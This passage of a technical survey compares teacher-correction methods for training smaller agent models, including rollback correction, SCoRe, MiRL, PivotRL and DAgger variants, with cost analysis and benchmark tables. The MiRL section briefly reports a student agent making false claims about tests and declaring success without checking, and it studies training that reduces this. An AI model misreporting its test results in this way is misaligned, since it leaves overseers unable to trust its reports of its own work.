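A step is *committed* if it stays in the trajectory, whether the student or the teacher chose it. A branch adds $r/q$ committed steps on average. Leviathan and colleagues derived the same formula for speculative decoding, except that their exponent is larger by one because the large model adds a token of its own even when it accepts the whole draft.

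Each branch needs one review, and each rollback needs a second query for the correction. This gives

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{committed step}} = \frac{1 + r}{r/q} = \frac{q}{r} + q.$$

With $K = 3$, for instance, $r$ is 0.271 and a branch adds 2.71 steps for 1.271 queries, or 0.47 queries per step.

| $K$ | Committed steps per branch | Queries per committed step | Discarded student steps per branch |
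|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 0.34 | 1.31 |
| 7 | 5.22 | 0.29 | 2.30 |

In the formula, $q/r$ is the number of reviews per step and $q$ is the number of corrections per step. Only the reviews become rarer as branches get longer. The student makes a mistake about every ten steps regardless of when the teacher reviews its work, and each mistake needs a correction and a rollback. Even with very long branches, the teacher answers at least $2q$, or 0.2, queries per step.

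Most of the saving in teacher queries comes from raising $K$ from 1 to 3, which removes more than half of them. Raising $K$ from 3 to 7 removes a further 0.18 queries per committed step and quadruples the discarded student steps per branch. In this model, $K = 7$ still uses less compute than $K = 3$ if a teacher query takes more than about 1.3 times the compute of a student step, which is almost certain with a much larger teacher. The argument for short branches must therefore rest on something the model leaves out, such as reviewers that miss errors in long branches or damage that a rollback can't undo.

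### The test of branch length

The designers collected data with four values of $K$ on three WebArena-Infinity applications: an email program, the account settings of a project-management tool, and the planning pages of a coding platform.

| $K$ | Success (%) | Reviews | Corrections | Total queries | Accepted branches (%) | Steps discarded per rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6 | 2,603 | 721 | 3,324 | 63.7 | 1.00 |
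| 3 | 51.9 | 1,744 | 785 | 2,529 | 37.1 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 1,708 | 881 | 2,589 | 23.0 | 2.73 |
| 7 | 50.6 | 1,227 | 604 | 1,831 | 20.9 | 3.43 |

They chose $K = 3$ because it had the highest success rate and needed fewer queries than $K = 1$. They think reviewing every step overuses the teacher, while long branches delay the rollback until some progress is lost.

The evidence for preferring $K = 3$ to $K = 7$ is weak. The percentages are consistent with a set of 320 tasks, of which the student solved 166 with $K = 3$ and 162 with $K = 7$. $K = 3$ also needed 698 more queries. Its lead was three tasks in the email program (65.0% against 60.0%) and one on the coding platform (28.6% against 27.9%). In the account settings, both values gave 72.5%, but $K = 3$ needed 1,495 queries and $K = 7$ needed 1,088.

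$K = 1$ scored 20 tasks lower than $K = 3$, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. A perfect reviewer would do no worse by checking more often. If the gap is real, a likely reason is that one action often shows too little. The designers note that some subtasks take several low-level actions before anyone can judge progress. With $K = 1$ the teacher must recognise a mistake immediately, since it can't return to the step in a later review. In the email program, however, $K = 1$ and $K = 3$ both reached 65.0%, though $K = 1$ needed 1,434 queries and $K = 3$ only 565.

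These scores were all measured during data collection, with the teacher helping, and have no error bars. Nobody trained a separate student on the data from each value of $K$, so the test doesn't show which branch length produces the best student. A setting with lower success during collection could still produce more useful corrections. Some developers review every step, despite the extra work, to get richer data. In the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), the teacher scores each action and can take over, and the stored trajectory includes the student's error, the teacher's reason for flagging it and the recovery.

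The savings were also smaller than the cost model predicts for a 10% error rate. At that rate, $K = 3$ should need 43% as many queries as $K = 1$, but in the test it needed 76%. One reason is that the teacher rejected far more than 10% of steps: the figure was 36% with $K = 1$. With $q = 0.36$, the model predicts 63% for $K = 3$ and 54% for $K = 7$, compared with 76% and 55% in the test. The close match at $K = 7$ is probably a coincidence. If 36% of steps were harmful independently of one another, the teacher would accept only about 4% of seven-step branches, but it accepted 21%. Either mistakes cluster or the teacher is more lenient with long branches.

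The query count also leaves out the size of each query. A review includes one screenshot for every action plus one of the result, so it has two images at $K = 1$ and eight at $K = 7$. If every branch ran to full length, the teacher looked at about 5,200 images in its reviews at $K = 1$, 7,000 at $K = 3$ and 9,800 at $K = 7$. By this measure, longer branches make more work for the teacher. The designers did not log image tokens, so the actual amount of image processing is unknown.

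The SRC paper doesn't claim that one branch length suits every task. As an extension, it suggests that the teacher divide the task into subgoals and review the student when it completes one or strays from the plan. Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, use a related idea in reinforcement learning, where the student learns from rewards for its own attempts. They adjust where the student starts and how far it continues according to how often it solves the task. If it succeeds less than a quarter of the time, it practises single actions from saved states. Between a quarter and three quarters, it starts partway through and plays to the end, and the starting point moves earlier as it improves. Above three quarters, it attempts the whole task. This took 56–61% fewer environment steps than ordinary reinforcement learning that always starts from the beginning,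 but the method wasn't compared with SRC.

### Two unresolved comparisons

SRC's efficiency advantage depends on the number of teacher queries per task, for which the paper gives incompatible figures. The main results report 12.01 queries per task on WebArena-Infinity. The appendix reports 41,252 queries in total, or 27.72 for each of the 1,488 completed tasks. Including the 825 tasks that timed out, got stuck or went missing lowers the average only to 17.8. The number of steps per attempt also differs (29.58 and 9.60), probably because the appendix counts only successful attempts, but that doesn't explain the difference in queries.

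The difference determines whether SRC uses fewer queries than the rival method in the same table, which used 27.42 per task. At 12.01, SRC uses less than half as many queries, but at 27.72 it has no advantage.

The competing method is a version of LEAP. *Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) introduced LEAP for language agents. A teacher with access to hidden information, such as where every object is, rewrites the reasoning and actions in the student's failed attempts. The student trains on the rewritten steps and then acts without the teacher. On a set of household text games, this raised the success rate of a small model from 65.7% to 91.8%.

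In the SRC experiments, the LEAP version scored 31.8% on WebArena-Infinity, below the final SRC student's 35.0%, but 26.8% on WebArena-Lite, above the student's 24.0%. It is unclear whether the LEAP scores come from a trained student acting alone, as they would in Choudhury and Sodhi's experiments, or from attempts with the teacher's help. The table lists exactly one teacher query per step for LEAP and none for students acting alone. If the teacher helped, the LEAP score on WebArena-Lite should be compared with SRC's score during collection, which is much higher at 36.0%. If the student acted alone, correcting a finished attempt step by step did at least as well on WebArena-Lite as reviewing short branches, though the 2.8-point lead is only about five tasks.

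## Correcting the earliest error after a full attempt and practising from that point

A teacher that reviews short branches has to judge an action before its consequences are clear. If it waits until the student has finished, it knows whether the attempt failed and can trace the failure to any step, but the student's work after the mistake is wasted. Lyu and colleagues take this approach in SCoRe (Student-Centered one-step Reinforcement), a method for agents that answer maths and factual questions by running Python code and searching the web. ICML 2026 lists the work under a new title, *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*.

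### How SCoRe collects corrections

In the main experiments the teacher is Qwen2.5-72B and the student is a model about a tenth of its size. Data collection works as follows:

1. The student clones about 4,100 of the teacher's trajectories, which teaches it the format. Each step is a short thought, a piece of code and the code's output.
2. The student attempts a new question and gives a final answer.
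3. The teacher compares this answer with the correct one, which its prompt includes. If the student was wrong, the teacher names the step where the error occurred.
4. The teacher writes a new thought and new code for that step only. The program discards the old step and everything after it.
5. The student continues from the corrected step. If it goes wrong again, the teacher corrects a later step in the same way. After five unsuccessful corrections, the program sets the question aside as too hard to teach.

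A second round of cloning then uses about 10,000 trajectories collected this way. Most questions needed only one correction. The teacher is prompted not to write as if it were fixing a mistake, so the trajectory reads like one uninterrupted solution. As in Speculative Rollback Correction, the student learns to avoid the error but gets no examples of recovering from it.

SCoRe treats a correct final answer as evidence that the correction was good, but a correct answer does not establish that the teacher chose the *first* harmful step. The teacher is prompted for the exact step where the error occurred, with no mention of the earliest error, and a student that samples its actions may succeed on a second try for reasons unrelated to the correction.

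### Practising from just before the error

Cloning corrected trajectories teaches the student only to copy, so SCoRe adds a phase of reinforcement learning with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for training language models. SCoRe samples a group of 16 attempts from the same starting point, and GRPO makes the actions in the better-than-average attempts more likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the student learns nothing from that group.

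SCoRe makes two changes to ordinary GRPO. Practice starts from the prefix before the student's original error, not from the question. The reward also depends on what the student does at the step where it went wrong before:

- A correct final answer earns the full reward.
- If the final answer is wrong but the student's action at that step matches the teacher's correction, it earns a smaller reward.
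- If the final answer is wrong and the action matches neither the correction nor the original error, it earns a smaller reward still.
- Repeating the original error and failing earns nothing.

A small language model checks whether two actions match. In the egg example, practice would start just before the student picked up the tomato. Taking the egg but failing later would earn the second reward. Picking up a plate would earn the third, although it is no better than picking up the tomato. The partial rewards are a rough guide, but they let the student learn from groups where every attempt fails.

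Starting later also makes training less noisy, at least in theory. Lyu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the updates, and this bound shrinks as the starting point moves towards the end. When the only reward comes at the end of the attempt, a bound of this type is proportional to the square of the number of remaining steps. Starting an eight-step attempt at step 3 leaves six steps and lowers the bound by 44%. The variance itself may fall by more or less than that.

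### How much each part adds

The first three rows of the table give average scores on eight maths and factual benchmarks, and the last row gives them for four benchmarks that require longer searches.

| Student | Cloning | Corrected data | Ordinary GRPO | Full SCoRe | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.5 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.3 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 46.7 | 51.7 |
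| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 40.2 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (longer searches) | 22.8 | 25.4 | 22.2 | 30.5 | 27.3 |

The 7B student comes within a point of a teacher ten times its size. Of its gain over cloning, 3.3 points come from corrected data and another 5.0 from reinforcement learning. More corrected data would not have matched the gain from reinforcement learning, since doubling the amount used for cloning brought no clear benefit.

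The lead over ordinary GRPO is less certain. The paper's text reports a lead of 6.3 points for the 7B student, but the averages in its table differ by only 2.4. The eight scores listed for the full method actually average 51.9, not the reported 50.8, which would put the student level with its teacher and 3.5 points ahead of GRPO. Most of the GRPO scores also come from an earlier paper by another group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SCoRe's changes.

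The ablations are a better test of those changes. The 7B student scored 48.4 without the short practice runs and 49.7 without the partial rewards. But two of the eight benchmarks are maths competitions with 30 problems each, so one problem moves the score on that benchmark by 3.3 points. Three of these competition problems account for more than half of the gap between the full method and the version without partial rewards. It is also unclear how the partial rewards work when practice starts from the question, because the student will rarely arrive at exactly the same prefix again. Removing the short runs may therefore weaken the partial rewards too.

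Lyu and colleagues also tested the students on 200 maths problems that remained unsolved even with the teacher's help. Corrected data raised accuracy on them from 0% to 17.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 24.3%. The starting figure is zero because they selected problems the student had failed, so some of the rise could come from trying again.

### Does error growth become linear?

Lyu and colleagues claim that correcting the first error reduces the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the number of steps $H$. Their theorem assumes that at every step, on the states the *student* reaches, the student disagrees with the teacher with probability at most $\varepsilon$. It concludes that

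$$c(\text{student}) \;\le\; c(\text{teacher}) + H\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is total expected cost. In the quadratic bound for behaviour cloning, $\varepsilon$ was the error rate on the *teacher's* states. The two bounds can't be compared directly, and the new one assumes most of what a training method has to achieve.

If a student in the 20-step task has a 5% error rate on the teacher's states and gets every step wrong after its first error, it is wrong on 39% of its own states on average, or $20 \times 0.39 = 7.8$ steps. The formula is linear in $H$, but $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the student's own states, which can itself grow with $H$ as errors compound. The proof doesn't use corrections, so the bound holds for any student with a low error rate on its own states, however it was trained.

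Corrected data alone may not produce such a student. The data comes from the student's own attempts, but the teacher has removed the errors, which remain when the student acts alone. In the 20-step task, about 36% of the states the student visits on its own come after an error, and the corrected trajectories are meant to contain no such states. The reinforcement learning phase includes some of them, since the student can make new mistakes there and must continue from them, but the theorem does not cover that phase.

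In the main text, the cost of a step is 1 if the student acts incorrectly and 0 otherwise. If "incorrectly" means "differently from the teacher", the theorem is true but limits only disagreements with the teacher, not failures.

The appendix extends the bound to any cost between 0 and 1 per step, but this version is false. A task with an inescapable pit is a counterexample. At each step outside the pit, the student has a 5% chance of falling in, and every later step then costs 1. Only one action is possible in the pit, so student and teacher agree there, and their rate of disagreement never exceeds 5%. Over 20 steps the bound allows an excess cost of 1, but the expected cost is about 7.2. The proof wrongly assumes that whenever the student agrees with the teacher, it incurs no more cost than the teacher would, but an earlier mistake may already have left the student in a worse state. Ross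 and colleagues account for this with the recoverability factor $u$, which is almost as large as $H$ in the pit example.

SCoRe's benchmarks mostly score only the final answer. An attempt can then lose at most one point, so behaviour cloning already has the linear bound $H\varepsilon$. The theorem therefore gives SCoRe no advantage on the tasks where Lyu and colleagues tested it.

They also write that at most one unchecked mistake occurs before the student returns to a path aligned with the expert. This describes data collection, when the teacher replaces the wrong step. After training, the teacher no longer replaces wrong steps, so the corrections help only if they have made mistakes less likely, which experiments have to test. The available results show no sign that the benefit grows with length. Corrected data added 3.3 points over cloning for the 7B student and 2.6 points on the longer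 searches, though those used a different student. Attempts were also limited to eight steps.

### When rollback only deletes text

When a model reasons in text without using tools, its state is just the text so far, so rolling back means deleting the end of that text, with no environment to restore. *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) applies a recipe much like SCoRe's to three such tasks: diagnosing faults in ventilation systems, diagnosing respiratory diseases and judging insider-trading cases.

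The student, an 8-billion-parameter model, writes its reasoning as a chain of labelled steps from evidence to mechanism to conclusion. A much larger teacher has the right conclusion and a set of written rules for the field, such as how a fault can spread through a ventilation system. It marks each step as verified, violated or unresolved. The first wrong step is the earliest one that violates a rule, similar to the first illegal action in a puzzle. This part of the training excludes attempts with an unresolved step before that point.

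The student first trains on repaired endings, then practises from the verified prefix with reinforcement learning. It is rewarded for repairing the broken step, keeping later steps valid, reaching the right conclusion and including every stage. Practice focuses first on errors about evidence, then on errors about mechanisms, then on errors about conclusions, because errors spread in that order.

| Training method | Every reasoning step valid (%) | Correct conclusion (%) |
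|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's reasoning | 52.6 | 68.2 |
| Teacher-corrected attempts, without locating the error | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole responses, same rewards | 64.4 | 77.1 |
| CausalOPD | 83.2 | 88.6 |

SCoRe's experiments lack this kind of comparison with reinforcement learning on whole responses. The rewards are the same in both rows, and the 18.7-point difference in valid reasoning comes from where practice starts. Shorter practice explains only part of the difference, since starting from a random step recovered 41% of the gain from locating the error. With CausalOPD, 4.4% of correct conclusions rested on invalid reasoning, compared with 15.7% for teacher-corrected attempts.

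These results depend heavily on the written rules. When the teacher relied on its own judgement instead, the share of fully valid reasoning fell to 60.7%, only a point above the method that doesn't locate errors. When it had the rules and the right conclusion, it found the exact first wrong step in 97–98% of the attempts that contained one. Few agent tasks come with rules this complete. Both training and testing also reward steps that a checker accepts. However, the final scoring used separately written reference chains, and human raters agreed with more than 90% of its verdicts.

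*MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model to answer questions about medical images without using reinforcement learning. When an attempt fails, a program finds the point where the student was most uncertain about its next words. A reviewer model, which isn't shown the correct answer, inspects the steps around that point, identifies the last valid one and writes a short hint. The hint might suggest looking at part of the image again, but it doesn't reveal what is there. The student itself then rewrites the rest, with up to five tries. The program, which has the correct answer, keeps the first rewrite that is correct and passes several quality checks. The hint stays in the training text, so the student also learns to write such hints for itself.

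Over three rounds, a 9-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 65.6% to 69.1%, compared with 66.9% after training on a stronger model's reasoning. Two further training runs ended within 0.3 points of the first. SCoRe and most methods of this type have not been checked with repeated runs.

Wang and colleagues also compared four ways of repairing failed attempts in the first round:

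| Repair method | Attempts repaired (%) | Accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything, no hint | 36.7 | 61.2 |
| Rewrite everything, with a hint | 57.8 | 63.2 |
| Keep the valid prefix, general hint | 64.5 | 64.2 |
| Keep the valid prefix, hint matched to the type of error | 71.8 | 67.2 |

Only the last method beat the untrained model's 65.6%. Keeping the good prefix seems to help, but doing so with a general hint still gave lower accuracy than no training. Successful repairs are also not always useful training examples. The 8,000 questions with the longest failed attempts were repaired less often than 8,000 random ones (55.7% against 67.5%), yet training on them gave higher accuracy (66.8% against 64.4%).

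### Training against recurring mistakes: MiRL

Correcting one error in one task may teach the student little about the next task. *MiRL* (Tian, Khan and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for mistakes that recur across many tasks and trains the student not to make them. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, works in a Linux terminal on tasks such as finding duplicate photos and listing them in a file. Tests check the result.

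To find the recurring mistakes, a larger model (the *localiser*) judges each command before it runs. It is given the history and the proposed command, but not the outcome of the attempt. It flags a command if an experienced engineer would avoid it because it raises the chance of failure. The same model then acts as teacher and writes a replacement, with up to three tries. Only an accepted command runs, so a flagged error does no damage, and the student can continue and make different errors later. Each recorded error therefore follows a history in which every error the localiser flagged has been corrected.

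Two attempts in each of 2,017 environments produced 12,746 errors, or about three per attempt. Another model, Claude Opus 5, sorted them into types. Eight types covered 52.1% of the errors, and three quarters of the environments had at least one of them. The most common was making false claims about tests, where the student runs a check that doesn't test what it is supposed to (15.4%). The next most common were repeating checks whose answer the student already knew (11.5%) and retrying a failed command without fixing the cause (11.2%). Most of the remaining errors depended on a detail of one task, such as dividing by 100 when the number had only one decimal place.

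Not all of these steps cause a setback. Repeating a check, like the second look at the kitchen counter, just wastes a turn. The localiser flagged commands like this nearly 1,500 times, despite instructions not to flag a command for being slow.

The student trains by reinforcement learning from prefixes that end just before these errors. Tian and colleagues sampled 80 prefixes for each error type, but could reproduce the recorded state exactly for only 219 of the 640. The student makes a group of 16 attempts from each prefix. An attempt earns a reward only if it passes the tests and a judge model finds that the student avoided the error in its first five steps. The student is never trained to copy the teacher's corrections, which served only to keep the original attempts going.

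SCoRe gives a small reward to a failed attempt that avoids the old error, while MiRL withholds the reward from a successful attempt that repeats it. MiRL's stricter rule makes sense for a habit such as declaring success without checking, because the declaration will sometimes be right by luck, and a reward for passing the tests would then reinforce the habit. The drawback is that in 42.2% of MiRL's groups every attempt earned zero, so the student learned nothing from them.

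The table gives scores in per cent on two terminal benchmarks as MiRL's parts are added one at a time. TMax-4B is the same base model after ordinary reinforcement learning with a pool of 14,600 environments.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 189 random environments, from the start of the task | 43.4 | 17.6 |
| 189 environments with recurring errors, from the start of the task | 37.4 | 16.5 |
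| The same environments, from just before the errors | 45.3 | 18.0 |
| The same, with the reward for avoiding the error (full MiRL) | 51.8 | 21.3 |
| TMax-4B | 47.4 | 20.6 |

MiRL beat TMax-4B on Terminal-Bench Lite with 35% of the attempts and, counting the larger models' fees, 56% of the total cost. The two are about equal on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where sixteen further test runs gave 21.1% and 20.2%, with standard errors of roughly 0.6 points. The Terminal-Bench Lite result may somewhat overstate MiRL's performance, because Tian and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which saved version of the student to report. They trained each method only once.

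Starting just before the errors added 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench Lite, but the baseline was unusually low. The environments with recurring errors are harder, and training on them from the start of the task did worse than training on random environments. Starting just before the errors scored only 1.9 points higher than training on random environments. The reward for avoiding the error added 6.5 points and seems more valuable.

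MiRL reduced the errors it targeted. Tian and colleagues took new prefixes where the untrained student had made false claims about tests, and sampled 16 continuations from each before and after MiRL. The share of samples that repeated the error fell from 26.7% to 8.1%. With a second judge model that was not used for the rewards, the rate fell similarly, from 29.8% to 11.7%. TMax-4B barely improved on this error.

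Given the same history again, the untrained student avoided its own recorded mistake about three times out of four, so many of these errors are chance slips rather than gaps in what the student can do. The states before them are good places to practise because a group of attempts will usually contain both good and bad actions to compare.

### Choosing starting points without finding errors

If states with mixed results are the useful ones to practise from, a method can look for them directly. *PivotRL* (2026) starts from the teacher's successful trajectories and samples several student actions at each step. A checker decides whether each action would do the same job as the teacher's. The method keeps only the steps where some actions pass and others fail, and where the average pass rate is low. The student then practises those single steps with reinforcement learning. The method doesn't need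 a model to find errors. On two benchmarks, 71% of randomly chosen steps would have taught the student nothing, because the sampled actions all passed or all failed.

Across four kinds of agent task, PivotRL raised the average score by 14.1 points, compared with 9.9 for cloning the same trajectories. PivotRL scored higher on three of the four. Cloning did better on fixing software bugs (37.4% against 32.7%), though PivotRL reached the accuracy of full reinforcement learning there with about a quarter of the turns. On a customer-service benchmark, training on every step instead of only the selected ones lowered PivotRL's score from 63.8% to 59.7%.

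Tian and colleagues also ran PivotRL in their terminal environments. It scored about 47% on Terminal-Bench Lite at half the cost of MiRL, slightly above the 45.3% that MiRL reached without its reward for avoiding errors. PivotRL had its own reward from a judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Still, it gives no evidence that starting practice just before a located error is better than starting wherever the student's actions are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

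## Supervising the student's states without looking for the first error

If PivotRL can choose useful practice points without finding any errors, the search for the first error may not be worth the effort. A teacher can reduce covariate shift by supplying the right actions in the states that the student reaches, without deciding which earlier step went wrong. Locating the error adds a judgement that may be mistaken, and rollback requires a way to restore an earlier state. In 43% of the failures that Rahman and colleagues studied, there was no single first mistake to locate. Rollback also discards the states that follow a mistake, although the student will reach some of them when it acts alone.

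### Handing over at a random turn

The bug-fixing attempt in the opening section, where the teacher took over after 29 turns, comes from a method that Lauffer and colleagues call *on-policy expert corrections*. It works as follows:

1. A program picks a turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the bug alone until that turn.
3. The teacher takes over and continues until it submits a patch. The program first rewrites the history in the teacher's usual format.
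4. Unit tests check the patch. The program discards attempts that fail, and attempts that the student finished before the handover.
5. The student trains only on the teacher's turns. Its own turns stay in the context, but the loss ignores them, which is called *masking*.

The environment never has to return to an earlier state. The teacher's actions start from a situation the student created and lead to a working patch. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, because the student controls only the first part of each attempt, but it can use a verifier. DAgger often collects a teacher's action without executing it, so no test can show whether the action would have worked.

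Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. In relative terms, it solved 14% more tasks than ordinary imitation with a 7B student and 13% more with a 32B student. The 32B student solved 39.0% of the tasks after training on 961 handover attempts and 961 ordinary teacher attempts, compared with about 34.4% after training on 2,000 ordinary attempts. The difference is 23 tasks, or about 1.5 standard errors if the two test runs are independent. Adding more ordinary attempts raised the score to 40.0%. An older model, cloned from about 5,000 teacher attempts, scored 36.4% in the same test setup, but its developers had reported 40.2%. Differences in test setup can therefore affect scores nearly as much as the training method does.

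Two details turned out to be essential:

| Tasks solved (%) | Before training | Full method | No masking | No repetition filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, SWE-bench Lite | 13.3 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| 32B student, SWE-bench Verified | 31.2 | 40.0 | 31.8 | 36.4 |

The repetition filter removes an attempt if the agent takes the same action three times in a row or reads files at least 20 times in a row. It removed 8.5% of the attempts in the 7B experiment and 3.6% in the 32B one. All the removed attempts had passed the unit tests, yet keeping them in the training data left the 7B student worse than before training. A passing test is weak evidence that every step was good, so even this method needs a crude search for bad behaviour. The filter may also remove useful examples. It would apparently reject the attempt from the opening section, in which the student opened files more than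 25 times in a row before the teacher rescued it.

Without masking, the 32B student also trained on its own turns, which removed almost all of its gain. This is a concern for Speculative Rollback Correction, where six out of seven training examples are the student's own actions. In that method, however, a teacher has reviewed and accepted each of those actions.

The timing of the handover made little difference. Lauffer and colleagues trained students on equal numbers of attempts with handovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30. The students solved 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6% of the tasks respectively, a range of eight tasks.

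### A teacher label for every turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. The student and teacher alternate at random, and the teacher labels every turn. Attempts count if they end in a valid patch, even if it fails the tests, so nothing confirms that the teacher's labels were good.

The teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. If all rounds have the same number of turns, the student chooses 28% of the actions. Even in the last round, the student has a $0.4^3$, or 6.4%, chance of taking the next three turns in a row. Training therefore covers many states just after a student's mistake, but almost none after a long run of mistakes, such as the 29 turns in the software example.

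The main competing method in this experiment was *on-policy distillation*. The student finishes an attempt alone, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. On-policy distillation therefore requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, whereas DAgger needs only the teacher's written actions.

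The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The scores cover the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that ran in the test setup.

| Training | 4B student (%) | 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO, on fewer tasks) | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning successful teacher attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
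| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher completes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, alternating by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

DAgger beat on-policy distillation by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger one. Each lead is about 17 or 18 tasks, or 1.2 to 1.4 standard errors if the test runs are independent, so neither is decisive. The lead was larger early in training. After about 3,000 training samples, the 4B student solved 20 of 100 test tasks with DAgger and 13 with distillation. Li and colleagues think the untrained student's attempts go wrong so early that labels on them are of little use.

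They also measured covariate shift directly, by comparing the 4B student's probabilities with the teacher's in states that the student reached alone, as it must after training. With cloning, the gap fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, whereas with DAgger it stayed near 0.10.

In the variant where the teacher completes the attempt, the student first acts for a random number of turns, up to 40. This resembles Lauffer and colleagues' on-policy expert corrections, except that the student also trains on teacher labels for its own turns. The variant scored about 2.5 to 3 points below alternating DAgger, a difference of roughly one standard error, so the best way to mix the two models is still unclear.

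### A teacher that knows the answer

Labelling a student's states can be harder than doing the task, because the teacher must first work out how to recover from the student's mistakes. LEAP (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) therefore gives the teacher information the student can't see. In the household games, this includes the objects' locations and a good sequence of actions.

When the teacher rewrites a step, it takes the student's earlier steps as given. In the egg example, it would replace turns 2 and 3 with taking the egg, and turn 4 with putting down the tomato. Nobody executes these corrections, and the student makes new attempts after each round of training.

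LEAP also raised the score on a shopping benchmark from 29.4 to 61.8, and success at writing terminal commands from 60.3% to 71.8%. GPT-4o, the teacher, scored 58.4 and 71.3% on these tasks without hidden information. Hidden information may matter more than a strong teacher, because an 8-billion-parameter student that served as its own teacher reached 91.8% on the household games, the same as with GPT-4o.

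But the teacher can also use what it knows too freely. If the egg is in the fridge and the student can't know this, a correction that sends it straight there teaches a guess. Choudhury and Sodhi's bound on the student's average loss per step, relative to the teacher, includes this problem:

$$\text{loss per step} \;\le\; u\,(\epsilon + \gamma).$$

Here $u$ is the recoverability factor from the opening section, defined for the informed teacher. The term $\epsilon$ is the gap between the teacher's actions and the best a student can do from the visible history, and $\gamma$ is the training error, which shrinks over the rounds. More hidden information improves the teacher but increases $\epsilon$.

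In the household games, the student's success rate was 73.1% when the teacher was told to make minimal use of its information, 91.0% with moderate use, and 5.2% when the teacher revealed the information openly. In the shopping tasks, the teacher is also prompted to correct only steps that are definitely wrong. LEAP therefore involves some error-finding, but the teacher can correct several steps and doesn't need to know which error came first.

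### Conflicting labels after a mistake

The main objection to labelling every state is that labels after an early error can conflict. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, describe this problem in on-policy distillation and call it *prefix failure*. Suppose a student makes a sign error in a maths problem and keeps writing. A teacher predicting the next word could reasonably continue the flawed argument, perhaps with "So", or begin a correction, perhaps with "Wait", and its probability splits between the two.

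How the student responds depends on the distillation loss, which is a form of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability, and reverse KL weights it by the student's. If the teacher gives "Wait" and "So" 50% each, while the student gives them 1% and 99%, forward KL pushes the student towards "Wait" about 11 times as hard as reverse KL does. Jiang and colleagues argue that forward KL can destabilise training by forcing the student towards words it almost never uses, while reverse KL barely teaches the correction.

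A second problem would remain even with a perfect teacher. Let $p$ be the text up to the error, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the words the student wrote next, and $c_1, c_2, \dots$ the words of a good correction. Learning the correction requires the examples

$$p \to c_1, \qquad p\,c_1 \to c_2, \qquad p\,c_1c_2 \to c_3.$$

But the student's text is fixed, so if the teacher keeps wanting to begin the correction, distillation supplies

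$$p \to c_1, \qquad p\,w_1 \to c_1, \qquad p\,w_1w_2 \to c_1.$$

Only the first example matches. The student learns to write "Wait" at many points in a bad argument, but is never trained on what should come after it.

Some direct evidence supports the split. *PIVOT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a number puzzle where, after an early error, the teacher was repeatedly uncertain between "Wait" and words such as "Let" or "So". Jiang and colleagues found that the teacher gave 6–8% of its probability to words such as "Wait" and "Actually" on students' attempts, and under 2% on corrected ones. These words also appear in sound reasoning, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the figures therefore don't locate failures or prove that conflicting labels harm training.

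Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's whole attempt, keeping the sound parts and fixing the rest, and then train the student on the rewritten text. The teacher never has to identify the first error, which they consider intractable to find exactly because that would mean searching a huge number of possible continuations.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. The 4B student had a separate 8B teacher. The 8B student was its own teacher and was given a reference solution in that role.

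| Training | 4B student (%) | 8B student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 35.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO, no teacher | 37.1 | 49.0 |
| Trajectory-Refined Distillation | 37.9 | 50.1 |

Distillation improved both students despite any conflicting labels, so any conflict seems to reduce the benefit of dense supervision without eliminating it. Rewriting added another 2 to 3 points in maths, but only 0.6 points for the 4B student on code. GRPO came within about a point of it in maths with the same computing time.

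The extra gain also probably doesn't come mainly from removing conflicts. In another experiment, a 4B model that served as its own teacher trained only on attempts that reached the right answer, chosen from eight per problem. Few of these attempts should contain an error that the student couldn't repair, yet average accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 36.7%, compared with 37.7% for rewriting. Selecting successful attempts also drops the problems the student never solves, which may hide some of the benefit of removing conflicts. But rewriting changes much more than the errors. For the 8B student, it shortened the typical attempt to about a ninth of its length and raised the share of correct answers from 65.8% to 81.4%.

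Other methods limit the damage but reintroduce some search for errors. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the whole response when the student succeeds. When the student fails, it uses only the part before the teacher's guidance begins to deteriorate. In *Pass the Baton* (2026), the teacher briefly takes over when it favours a correction but the student continues without one, so their disagreement serves as an error detector.

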